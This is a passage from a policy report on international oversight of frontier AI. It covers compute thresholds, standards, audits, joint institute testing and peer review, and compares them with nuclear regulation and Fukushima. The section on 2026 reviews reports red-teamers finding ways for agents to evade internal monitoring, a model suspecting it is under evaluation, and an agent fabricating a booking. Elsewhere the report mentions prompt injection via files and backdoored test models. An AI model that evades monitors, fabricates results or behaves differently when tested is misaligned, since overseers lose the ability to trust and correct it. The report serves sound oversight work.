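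A threshold based on capability would avoid these adjustments. Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by what it can do rather than by a fixed amount of computing power, and point out that the frontier also depends on a system's tools and permissions. A law might cover any model that can break into a defended company network without human help, however its developer trained it. But a developer may not know whether a model will qualify until after training and testing it. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can also significantly alter a test result.

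California asks its reviewers to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Computing power better meets both criteria. It would be sensible to use computing power to decide who must register and test, and the test results to decide which models need stronger safeguards. Members should also be able to add a model below the computing threshold if tests show it is dangerous.

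### Who writes the technical standards?

The body would not have to write every test itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, so specialists from the two countries can work on technical texts there together. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack a hospital.

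ISO standards often take about three years to write, which is too slow for tests of frontier models. The committee would be more useful for things that change slowly, such as definitions, the structure of a test report and the qualifications of auditors. The body could then list the current tests in its annex.

The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty. But the standards for high-risk AI systems were late, and Cooley reports that the key ones were not yet available when the Commission proposed changing the timetable in November 2025. The delay to the timetable became law in July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). An international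 body that waited for finished standards could face the same delay.

For general-purpose models, the EU used its code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year, with comments from companies and others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the code may indicate the norms developers worldwide will be expected to follow. An international body could borrow from the code without adopting the AI Act, although China and the United States might be reluctant to start from a European text.

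### Company influence and weaker rules

Companies play a large part in writing standards. OpenAI participates in SC 42 and in a consortium led by the American standards agency. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI. OpenAI could therefore influence both a standard and the criteria used to assess its own models against it. It is also working with Anthropic and Google on the industry-run authority described earlier, according to a 2026 report in The Straits Times on the three companies' plans.

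The body needs the companies' engineers, and some of what OpenAI proposes would make its own claims easier to check. For example, it wants assessors to disclose which tools a model had and how the assessors tried to draw out its abilities. Companies could reasonably supply evidence and comment on drafts, while only public authorities vote on the annex. The authorities should publish the companies' comments and their own reasons. They should also pay for academics and smaller countries to attend, because otherwise the people with the largest travel budgets will write most of the text.

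Another objection is that common rules will be only as strict as the least willing member will accept. New York offers some support for this, since it cut its maximum fines by 90% when it moved closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois copied the template and added yearly audits. A shared minimum does not have to weaken every member's rules, provided that members may exceed it.

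Companies may try to remove the freedom to set stricter rules. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI supports alignment among the three states as a way to reduce fragmentation and prepare for a federal framework. If Congress passed a framework that barred stricter state rules, the minimum would become a maximum. An international agreement should therefore expressly allow members to set stricter rules, even though companies would still face some of the differences they hoped to remove.

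### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Governments also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Chinese assessors look mainly for forbidden political content, while the American state laws focus on mass casualties and loss of control. A definition of "safe" that covered both would either be very vague or require democracies to accept censorship as a safety measure. The members could instead agree on a short list of dangers they all want to avoid, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on hospitals, and leave the rest to national law.

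Even for those dangers, test results need interpretation. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer difficult biology questions but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether novices do better with the model than without it. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. If a test result were inconclusive, Righetti's approach might allow a release that Miotti and Wasil's would stop.

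No shared test can settle who should bear the burden of proof, but the members could still require each authority to record the test result, the remaining doubts and its reasons for allowing or stopping a release. An authority that reached the opposite decision could then see whether it disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

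## How could authorities audit AI companies and one another?

Before an authority relies on another country's decision about a model, it needs to trust both the company's evidence and the foreign authority that judged it. Developer audits test the evidence, and peer reviews test the authority.

AI companies already let outsiders test their models, mostly on terms the companies set. AI safety authorities do not yet review one another, although nuclear, aviation and financial regulators have done so for years.

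### Auditing a developer

Stein and colleagues divide audits of advanced AI by subject into governance, security and the model itself. They also split the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different people can do each part. For example, a government institute might design a hacking test, a private firm run it, and the regulator decide whether the result is acceptable.

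Suppose the regulator in the hospital case orders an audit of the developer's next model. It first has to decide which version of the model to audit, with which tools and safeguards, and which of the company's claims to check. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot break into a defended network without human help. The regulator and the company should also agree on what will happen if the claim is false. Stein and colleagues advise developers to commit to such consequences before the audit. A company that has already announced a release date has a strong incentive to dispute them afterwards.

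Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, they use the model as a customer would and see only its answers. Deeper access lets them study its inner workings. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the deepest access includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the values it computes while it runs, and the ability to train it further. Auditors who can train the model further can try to make it stop refusing dangerous requests, which shows what criminals could do if they stole the model.

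Auditors need to examine how a company handles a frontier model as well as test the model itself, because much of the model's safety depends on that handling. They need the company's own test results, its incident and monitoring logs, and a record of any exceptions it made to its safety framework. They also need to talk to staff without managers present. At OpenAI, for example, auditors who interviewed staff might have connected the near miss that one team saw in May with the outage that other staff handled in July. An auditor who read only the written procedures would probably have missed the connection.

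The auditors then write up their findings, separating observations from conclusions, and send the company a draft. The company might have two weeks to correct factual errors and propose repairs, but it should not be able to change the conclusions. The regulator receives the full report and publishes a version without the secrets, together with the company's reply. Some months later the auditors return to test the repairs. They should also check whether the company has changed the model since the audit, because the audit applies only to the version they saw.

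### Who sees the secrets?

In nine case studies, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when the information is sensitive, claims are expensive to check, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could get badly hurt. American aviation officials take part in every step of approving an aircraft, whereas private auditors check the security of radio devices and the government checks the auditors. For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the tests that need deep access to a model, while private firms could do most of the rest under public supervision. The researchers did not measure which regimes worked best, so this division of labour is a sensible starting point but unproven.

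Private auditors who depend on the developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. A regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the auditor from an approved pool and paying it partly from a fee on the industry.

Deep access is harder to arrange across borders. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction. The hospital's authority would then have to accept the results from the country where the model was trained or do without them.

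A country could help test a model trained abroad. For example, it could write twenty tasks based on the computer systems its hospitals use and send them to the training country's institute. The institute would run the tasks on the developer's premises and return the scores and logs. The model's weights would never leave the building, and foreign experts with security clearance could watch. The institute would keep the tasks confidential, because a company that knew them could train its model to do well on them.

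Authorities elsewhere would need more than the public version of the report. They could receive a confidential version that describes the methods and weaknesses but leaves out details of how the company trains its models. Someone other than the company, perhaps the home regulator, should decide what to leave out, and the auditors should be free to record an objection.

### One audit for five regulators

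Medical device makers have long had to satisfy several countries' inspectors about the same factory. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit can serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators started a pilot in 2014 and launched the full programme in 2017.

A company that makes heart monitors, for example, hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised. The auditors check the company against ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, and against the extra requirements of each participating country where it sells. They grade each failing from 1 to 5, with a higher grade if it directly affects the device or if they have found it before. If they find a very serious problem, they must tell the regulators within five working days. The company must explain how it will fix the failings, and the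 auditors return every year.

The regulators share the report, but each makes its own decision. Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of a routine inspection but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects something is wrong. The regulators also check the auditors, partly by watching them at work.

A similar programme for AI could start with duties that several jurisdictions already share, such as keeping a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, and add a short section for each country. An early opportunity will come in 2028, when Illinois starts requiring yearly audits. The EU AI Office could use the same audit reports if it had a say in choosing the auditors and they added a section on the EU's code of practice.

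The device programme examines how a company works, while regulators assess the safety of particular devices separately. It is therefore a good model for audits of an AI company's governance and security but a poor one for hacking tests. The programme was also able to build on a standard that had existed since 1996 and on auditors who knew it. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard or pool of auditors yet. Yearly visits may also be too infrequent for AI, because a developer may release several models between them.

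### When institutes test the same model

The Network's joint exercises provide the best evidence on whether authorities could rely on one another's model tests. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part in the exercises on languages and agents. The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the later exercises. Singapore and South Korea have since run a further test of their own.

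| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and questions in 14 languages | Scores on the same test differed by up to 9 points |
| Languages | Mainly Singapore; all nine judged answers | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and attempts to get round safeguards, in 10 languages | On average, 85% and 74% of answers were acceptable |
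| Agents: fraud and data leaks | Mainly Singapore; all nine contributed | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages | On average, the agents handled about 46% and 23% of tasks safely |
| Agents: hacking | United Kingdom, EU, Australia | Two, unnamed | 119 hacking exercises | The choice of exercises mattered more than any setting |
| Data leaks, 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three, unnamed | 12 routine office and customer-service tasks | No model was fully correct and safe throughout |

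In the pilot, the institutes used easy public tests so that they could compare methods. On school maths, Singapore's institute gave the model a score of 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. They then compared code and logs, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, and found that their software extracted the model's final answers in different ways and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

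The American and British scores on the reading test differed because the two countries prompted the model differently, not because either made a mistake. The American institute had the model reason step by step, spent time refining its instructions and got a score of 82.7. Britain used basic instructions, which show what the model does with little help, and got 73.3. A regulator worried about skilled criminals would want the American score because it is closer to the best the model can do.

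Judging the answers was also difficult. In the language exercise, an AI model assessed each answer and people checked its work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the AI judge passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Canada's institute, which judged the Cantonese answers in a Canadian setting, found that some requests meant to test misuse no longer did so there, a kind of disagreement that better software won't remove.

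The exercise on agents was harder still. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. For example, the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Canada's institute noticed that the agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in files better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The institute therefore expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

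Faults in the test environment can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. In one hacking exercise, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Across the hacking exercises, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of technical faults. The faults did not necessarily cause all these failures, but a regulator relying on the scores could have underestimated both models' hacking ability.

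Singapore and South Korea then tested what happens when two institutes agree on the tasks and scoring criteria but each build their own software. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as preparing handover emails for new employees without including the previous employees' passwords. On Singapore's six tasks, Singapore found one model fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs (58.3%), while South Korea found the same model fully correct and safe in 21 of 60 (35.0%).

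In the other five comparisons of a model on a set of tasks, the two institutes' results were within five points of each other, which is encouraging. But agents can behave differently and still get similar totals. On South Korea's tasks, both institutes found another model fully correct and safe in just under a fifth of runs, but about one in five safety checks did not apply in South Korea's setup, compared with one in forty in Singapore's. Most of those in South Korea's setup did not apply because the agent never got far enough to do anything risky.

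### Chance, or a different method?

Suppose two institutes each give a model 200 hacking tasks. One records 68 successes (34%) and the other 86 (43%). Before looking for a cause, they should check whether chance could explain the nine-point gap.

If the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and each institute uses *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

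√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

Here the standard error is √[(0.34 × 0.66 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 200], or about 4.8 percentage points, so the gap is 1.9 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both institutes, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out luck. With 800 tasks at each institute and the same percentages, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and chance would produce such a gap less than 0.1% of the time.

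This calculation assumes that the institutes drew their tasks separately from a large pool. If they used the same 200 tasks, they can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing results task by task. Suppose the model succeeded at both institutes on 60 tasks, only at the first on 8 and only at the second on 26. The totals are still 68 and 86, but the standard error falls to about 2.8 points, and the gap is more than three times that. Sharing the individual results improves precision about as much as nearly tripling the number of tasks would, with almost no extra work.

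The institutes should plan for this. If they used separate tasks, each institute would need about 450 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of nine points. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the Network (now called NAAIMES), recommends this kind of calculation, known as a power analysis.

Testing on more tasks can show that a gap between scores is real, but not what caused it. When Singapore's software misread some of the maths answers, a longer test would have made the score more precise but still wrong. The institutes found the cause by looking at one another's code.

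Authorities therefore need common testing methods before they agree to accept one another's results. Otherwise, if a rule required extra safeguards for any model that succeeds on more than 40% of the tasks, a developer would take its model to the institute that reports 34%, and every other authority would have to accept the result. An institute that wanted to attract developers might have a reason to test less thoroughly.

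The methods can differ in some respects. NAAIMES says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but that they may need different prompts for different models to see the best each can do. Authorities could set a minimum effort for finding those prompts and run joint trials until their results agreed closely enough. They could then recognise one another's results for that type of test only.

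Simple automated tests would be the natural place to start, and the Network's guidance covers only these. It leaves out agents and attacks on safeguards, which matter most for the hospital case, and doesn't explain how to interpret results. According to AISI, the members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### What outsiders found in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published several reviews in the autumn of 2026 that show what auditors can learn inside a company. In one, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn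 by trial and error. Tests of a finished model would not have exposed this gap. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

METR was less reassuring about Anthropic. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against its intentions was low. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. A foreign authority told only that METR agreed would be badly misled. The conclusion also might not hold for the next, more capable model.

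Redactions make such reports harder to rely on. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. This is a poor reason to keep the evidence from regulators, even if it may justify keeping it from competitors.

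Both companies have since agreed to closer scrutiny. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with METR and three other organisations, and can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. These arrangements are better than occasional visits, but they depend on the companies' consent. A regulator with legal powers could require them and read material withheld from the public.

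Models that suspect they are being tested are harder to audit. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This does not prove that it behaved differently as a result, but suspicion can change behaviour. In the test by Singapore and South Korea, one agent could not open a flight-booking site, decided that it was in a demonstration and made up the reservation. Auditors can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with logs of the model's ordinary use.

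An audit can establish that a particular version of a model broke into a particular network, that a safeguard withstood the attacks the auditors tried, or that the company followed its procedures in the sampled cases. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because it might have succeeded with better tools or more time. No audit can yet certify that a model is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues point out that the British institute has said the same about its own evaluations.

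### Reviewing an authority

A peer review would begin with the authority's answers to a standard questionnaire. A team of perhaps six people from other members would then visit for two weeks. They would interview officials, companies and auditors, and choose some case files at random. They would send the authority a draft, consider its reply and publish both. About two years later some of them would return to see what had changed.

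The reviewers would need far fewer technical secrets than auditors do. To find out whether the regulator in the hospital case had read the auditors' report, they would need the regulator's letters, minutes and decisions, but not the model's weights. This could make peer review possible between countries that would never let each other's experts into their AI companies. The host could remove sensitive details from the files, as long as the reviewers chose which files to see.

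Stein and colleagues judge auditing bodies by their independence, capacity, competence and access to information. Those criteria, together with the weaknesses of today's authorities, suggest the following checks.

| What to check | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The law, and cases in which the authority used it | A developer can refuse to hand over information |
| Independence | Who appoints and dismisses the head, and who can overrule findings | Ministers or companies can stop a report |
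| Skilled staff | Number of evaluators, vacancies, and results in joint tests | The authority depends on the developer to run its tests |
| Inspections done | Audits planned and completed, and a sample of the files | The authority examines only companies that volunteer |
| Penalties imposed | Orders and fines, how long they took, and whether the company complied | Serious findings lead to nothing |

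The review should cover a country's whole system, not just one office. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, would do well on skills but badly on legal powers, which Parliament would have to change. The figures also need interpretation, because an authority that has imposed no fines may oversee well-behaved companies, be ignoring violations or, like South Korea's, still be in a grace period. Reviewers could usually find out which was true by reading the files.

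Joint tests could also assess the staff who carry them out. Organisers already check laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water by sending them identical samples and comparing their results. The international body could send each institute a model secretly trained to misbehave when given a certain phrase. If an institute missed the problem, both it and the authorities that relied on its tests would know that it needed to improve.

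The 22 indicators that Qiao and colleagues used to assess 24 countries could serve as a first draft of the questionnaire. Over 40% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for independent verification, but only about a fifth had such arrangements for reducing risks and controlling how AI is deployed. Fewer than 30% had them for recognising one another's certificates and enforcing rules across borders. Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the assessment as a ranking. It used public information, so a country could do well by publishing good procedures that nobody follows. A visiting team would be more likely to notice this.

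Peer reviewers may be too polite, especially if they expect the same colleagues to review them next year. Including a few independent experts and publishing the report would help. For now, a more serious objection is that each review could take scarce evaluators away from testing models. Former regulators and lawyers could do most of each review, because only the checks on skills and test methods need people who can evaluate a model.

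If an authority did badly in a review, the other members could stop accepting its audits, though the body could not fine it. For example, if the reviewers found that the regulator in the country where the model was trained had filed the auditors' report without reading it, the authority in the hospital's country could demand its own tests of the developer's next model.

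## What can be learned from nuclear regulators?

Nuclear regulators have reviewed one another's work since the 1990s. One team examined Japan's regulator less than four years before the Fukushima accident and missed much of what was wrong.

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often confuse two jobs of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safeguards and safety. For safeguards, the agency's own inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For safety, which means preventing accidents, the agency writes standards and organises reviews, but national regulators stay in charge and the agency cannot shut down a dangerous reactor. The Venice proposal for a forum of AI authorities is much closer to the IAEA's safety work.

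### A treaty without penalties

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. A treaty requiring them to warn one another of accidents had been ready only five months after the explosion.

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) leaves each country responsible for its own plants. Each country must license and inspect them, enforce its rules, and keep its regulator separate from any organisation that promotes nuclear energy. The Convention covers only civil power plants on land. It has no penalties, and countries that disagree about its meaning only "consult" each other. The drafters called it an "incentive Convention" because they expected governments to improve safety if other governments regularly questioned them.

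The latest round of questions took about eight months. Countries had to submit national reports by 1 September 2025. Other members could send written questions until 15 December, and the answers were due by 16 March 2026. In April the delegates met in Vienna for two weeks and split into seven groups, each mixing countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each group discussed its members' reports and agreed on a list of good practices, challenges and suggestions for each country. Countries are expected to report at the next meeting on what they did in response.

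According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), the 98 members answered all but 79 of the 5,481 written questions they received. Eleven members did not attend and 13 sent no report, but none of these members has a nuclear power plant. China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all took part, which is encouraging for efforts to bring rival powers into one forum on AI.

The reviews have weaknesses, though. The groups used different standards to pick out good practices, despite having a common checklist. They also agree on each country's review by consensus, which probably softens the criticism. After the 2026 meeting, Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, announced in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants had agreed the country was meeting its obligations. That may well be true, but the groups' debates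 are confidential, so outsiders cannot find out how hard anyone questioned Lithuania.

The Convention also can't help much when a state loses control of a plant. One member, evidently Ukraine, told the 2026 meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), Britain complained that Russia's presence prevents Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant. Other members could only record their disagreement.

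### Missions, clubs and shared design reviews

A government that wants closer scrutiny can invite a team from the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service. The team, mostly senior regulators from other countries, compares the host's laws and practices with the agency's safety standards. The service began in 2006 and carried out more than eighty missions in its first ten years, according to the IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide*. The agency described the service as a way for regulators to learn from one another and said it was "neither an inspection nor an audit".

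Regulators also meet in smaller groups. The heads of the regulators in eight countries with large nuclear industries, including the United States, France and Japan, founded the International Nuclear Regulators' Association in 1997, and South Korea joined later. Its members discuss common problems in private and do not set binding rules.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, founded in 1999, went further. Its members wrote nearly 300 specific safety requirements for existing reactors, called "reference levels". Each country compared its own rules and plants with the list, and regulators from other countries checked the answers. They gave an A if the country met the requirement, a B if it differed for a good reason and a C if it needed to change something. The members promised to make these changes by 2010 through national law. After Fukushima, they added requirements on natural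 hazards.

This method would suit AI authorities well. A reference level might require developers to keep an agent's logs for a year, or to check a model's isolation before testing its hacking skills. Countries could adopt it by statute, regulation or licence condition, and everyone could see which countries were still rated C.

Several regulators can also study one design together. From 2006 a group of them pooled their work on new reactors, though each still decided for itself whether to license them. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly told the makers of a new reactor, the EPR, that its safety systems were not independent enough of its ordinary control systems. The makers would have found it much harder to dismiss three regulators than one. AI authorities could jointly study a model that a company plans to release in all their countries.

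### The review that missed Fukushima's regulator

Japan set up its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001, after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. As the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* explains, the government put NISA inside the energy agency of the economy ministry. The ministry was responsible for energy supply, including nuclear power, so the same minister was in charge of both promoting and regulating reactors. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission double-checked NISA's work, and from 2003 a third organisation carried out some of the inspections.

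In June 2007 ten foreign experts spent six days reviewing NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator. The head of France's nuclear regulator led the team, which included an American and a Chinese official. They had already studied NISA's self-assessment, and a smaller group had visited in February. The experts interviewed officials, watched an inspection and visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station, which an earthquake damaged about two weeks later.

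IAEA standards require a regulator to be "effectively independent" of anyone who promotes nuclear technology. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) found that NISA met this requirement, noting that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. It suggested that Japan could make NISA's independence from the energy agency clearer in its legislation "in future", but its formal recommendation was to clarify the roles of NISA and the Commission. Independence was not among the five priorities it listed, which included better planning for staff and more attention to human error.

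People later remembered the IAEA's 2007 review of Japan as tougher than it was. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (June 2011) reported that the IAEA had just told Japan to guarantee its regulator's independence, and that it had given the same advice in 2007. The 2007 text hardly supports the second claim. A government that read it at the time could reasonably have concluded that its arrangements were sound.

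Japan did little about the advice it did receive. NISA was still inside the economy ministry when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, and no follow-up team had visited. Japanese regulator Masakazu Shima later said that the 2007 mission had also raised problems with inspections and that Japan never took action, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016).

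The tsunami knocked out the plant's power supplies, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006, a year before the foreign experts visited, that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity.

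The commission also found that NISA knew of emergency measures that American regulators had ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but had not passed them on to the power companies. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them. An international forum can pass warnings to the responsible regulators, but the regulators still have to act on them.

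According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, the prime minister appointed a second committee of academics, lawyers and others, and asked it to work independently of the government. The committee blamed a "myth" of nuclear safety, which had kept companies and officials from taking the danger seriously. The head of the IAEA reached a similar conclusion in 2015. He wrote that people in the industry had considered an accident on the scale of Fukushima "simply unthinkable" and that regulators had not challenged them (Dalton, 2015, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was 'Simply Unthinkable', Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). According to an IAEA summary, nobody had considered that several reactors at one site might fail together.

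Six days of interviews were unlikely to uncover any of this. The experts could see where NISA stood in the government, and they accepted the legal promise that safety would come first. To test that promise, they would have needed to look at cases where safety was expensive, such as NISA's response after it learned of the tsunami risk. This is a strong reason for reviewers of AI authorities to choose case files themselves.

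Several AI safety authorities are in a position rather like NISA's. The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the British institute belongs to a ministry that also wants the AI industry to grow. Neither would clearly pass the test of independence applied to nuclear regulators, though this does not show that either has been lenient with a company. A review team should ask when the staff last published something their minister disliked.

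### What changed afterwards

In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. An IAEA team that spent 12 days reviewing the new regulator in January 2016 found it independent and transparent but asked it to strengthen its technical competence (IAEA, 2016). The team also criticised its inspections, and the regulator's chairman publicly accepted the criticism. Japan changed its inspection law in 2017. When a team returned in 2020, its leader found "considerable headway", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*.

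Peer review seems to have worked better the second time, but Fukushima had already made Japan far more willing to listen, so nobody can tell how much the review added. Later teams have also been more direct. In 2017, one publicly noted challenges to the independence of Nigeria's regulator (IAEA, 2017). The follow-up visit probably matters as much as frankness, because knowing that a team will return gives officials a deadline.

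### The amendment that failed

After Fukushima, Switzerland tried to put stricter rules into the Convention. In December 2013 it proposed an amendment requiring countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to use these objectives to identify improvements to existing plants, which could have been expensive for those with many old reactors.

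Two-thirds of the members voting in 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. The Convention allows such a conference to adopt amendments by a two-thirds majority, but the members decided to proceed only by consensus. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported that Russia and the United States opposed the amendment. Opponents argued that it would stall in national parliaments for years, according to Nasralla (2015) in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Their concern was reasonable, since three-quarters of the members would have had to ratify it.

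On 9 February 2015 the members unanimously adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) includes the text. Under the declaration, new plants should meet objectives close to the Swiss ones. Countries should also regularly assess the safety of existing plants and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The members agreed to cover these principles in their national reports, so other countries could at least ask about them.

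Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, Hans Wanner, told Bloomberg that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But he called the result a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, on the website of his agency, ENSI. Both judgements are defensible. The declaration added no legal duty, but the members reaffirmed its principles in 2023 and still followed them in their national reports for the 2026 meeting.

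The EU had meanwhile written a similar objective into binding law in July 2014, which it could do because its members already had common institutions and the countries opposing the Swiss amendment had no vote there. Rafael Grossi, who was president of the 2015 conference and now heads the IAEA, thought that splitting the Convention into two tiers would be "a clear loss". I expect the same choice to arise early for AI, because requiring every member's consent for each new duty will keep the number of duties small.

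### Counting plutonium

Safeguards depend much less on trust. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors visit the sites, compare the operator's records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras behind. For each site they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

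If a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg, shipped 35 kg and ended with 103 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. The inspectors must work out whether measurement errors could explain the gap. They treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, so the inspectors cannot rely on the arithmetic alone.

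The arithmetic also doesn't cover material that a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. How much inspectors can conclude about a country still depends on which agreements it has signed. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007), which covers 162 states, therefore gives separate findings for each type of agreement.

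Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count nuclear material, but they would also need records of how each data centre used the chips, which a count does not show. Counting does not work for a finished model, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, whereas a theft of 8 kg of plutonium would reduce the stock. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, inspectors cannot track the copies.

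### How far the comparison holds

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defended the nuclear comparison because training frontier models takes huge, visible data centres and scarce chips. He expected regulators to be able to concentrate on five to ten companies. He noted that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each nuclear-related good under international export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. By his estimate, the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and as much electricity as the largest nuclear power plants produce, which a state would struggle to hide.

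Belfield acknowledged that his case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. More efficient methods are a serious problem. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cited, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only 1,000 in four years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Inspectors could therefore monitor the training of the newest models, but would gradually lose track of other developers as they caught up.

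Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House argued in a 2023 article that the nuclear governance model "won't work for AI". Others have objected to the politics more than the technology. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, warns that people who draw on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed. It points out that states now tend to extend existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements. This objection applies more strongly to an inspectorate than to a forum, because a forum could begin without a treaty.

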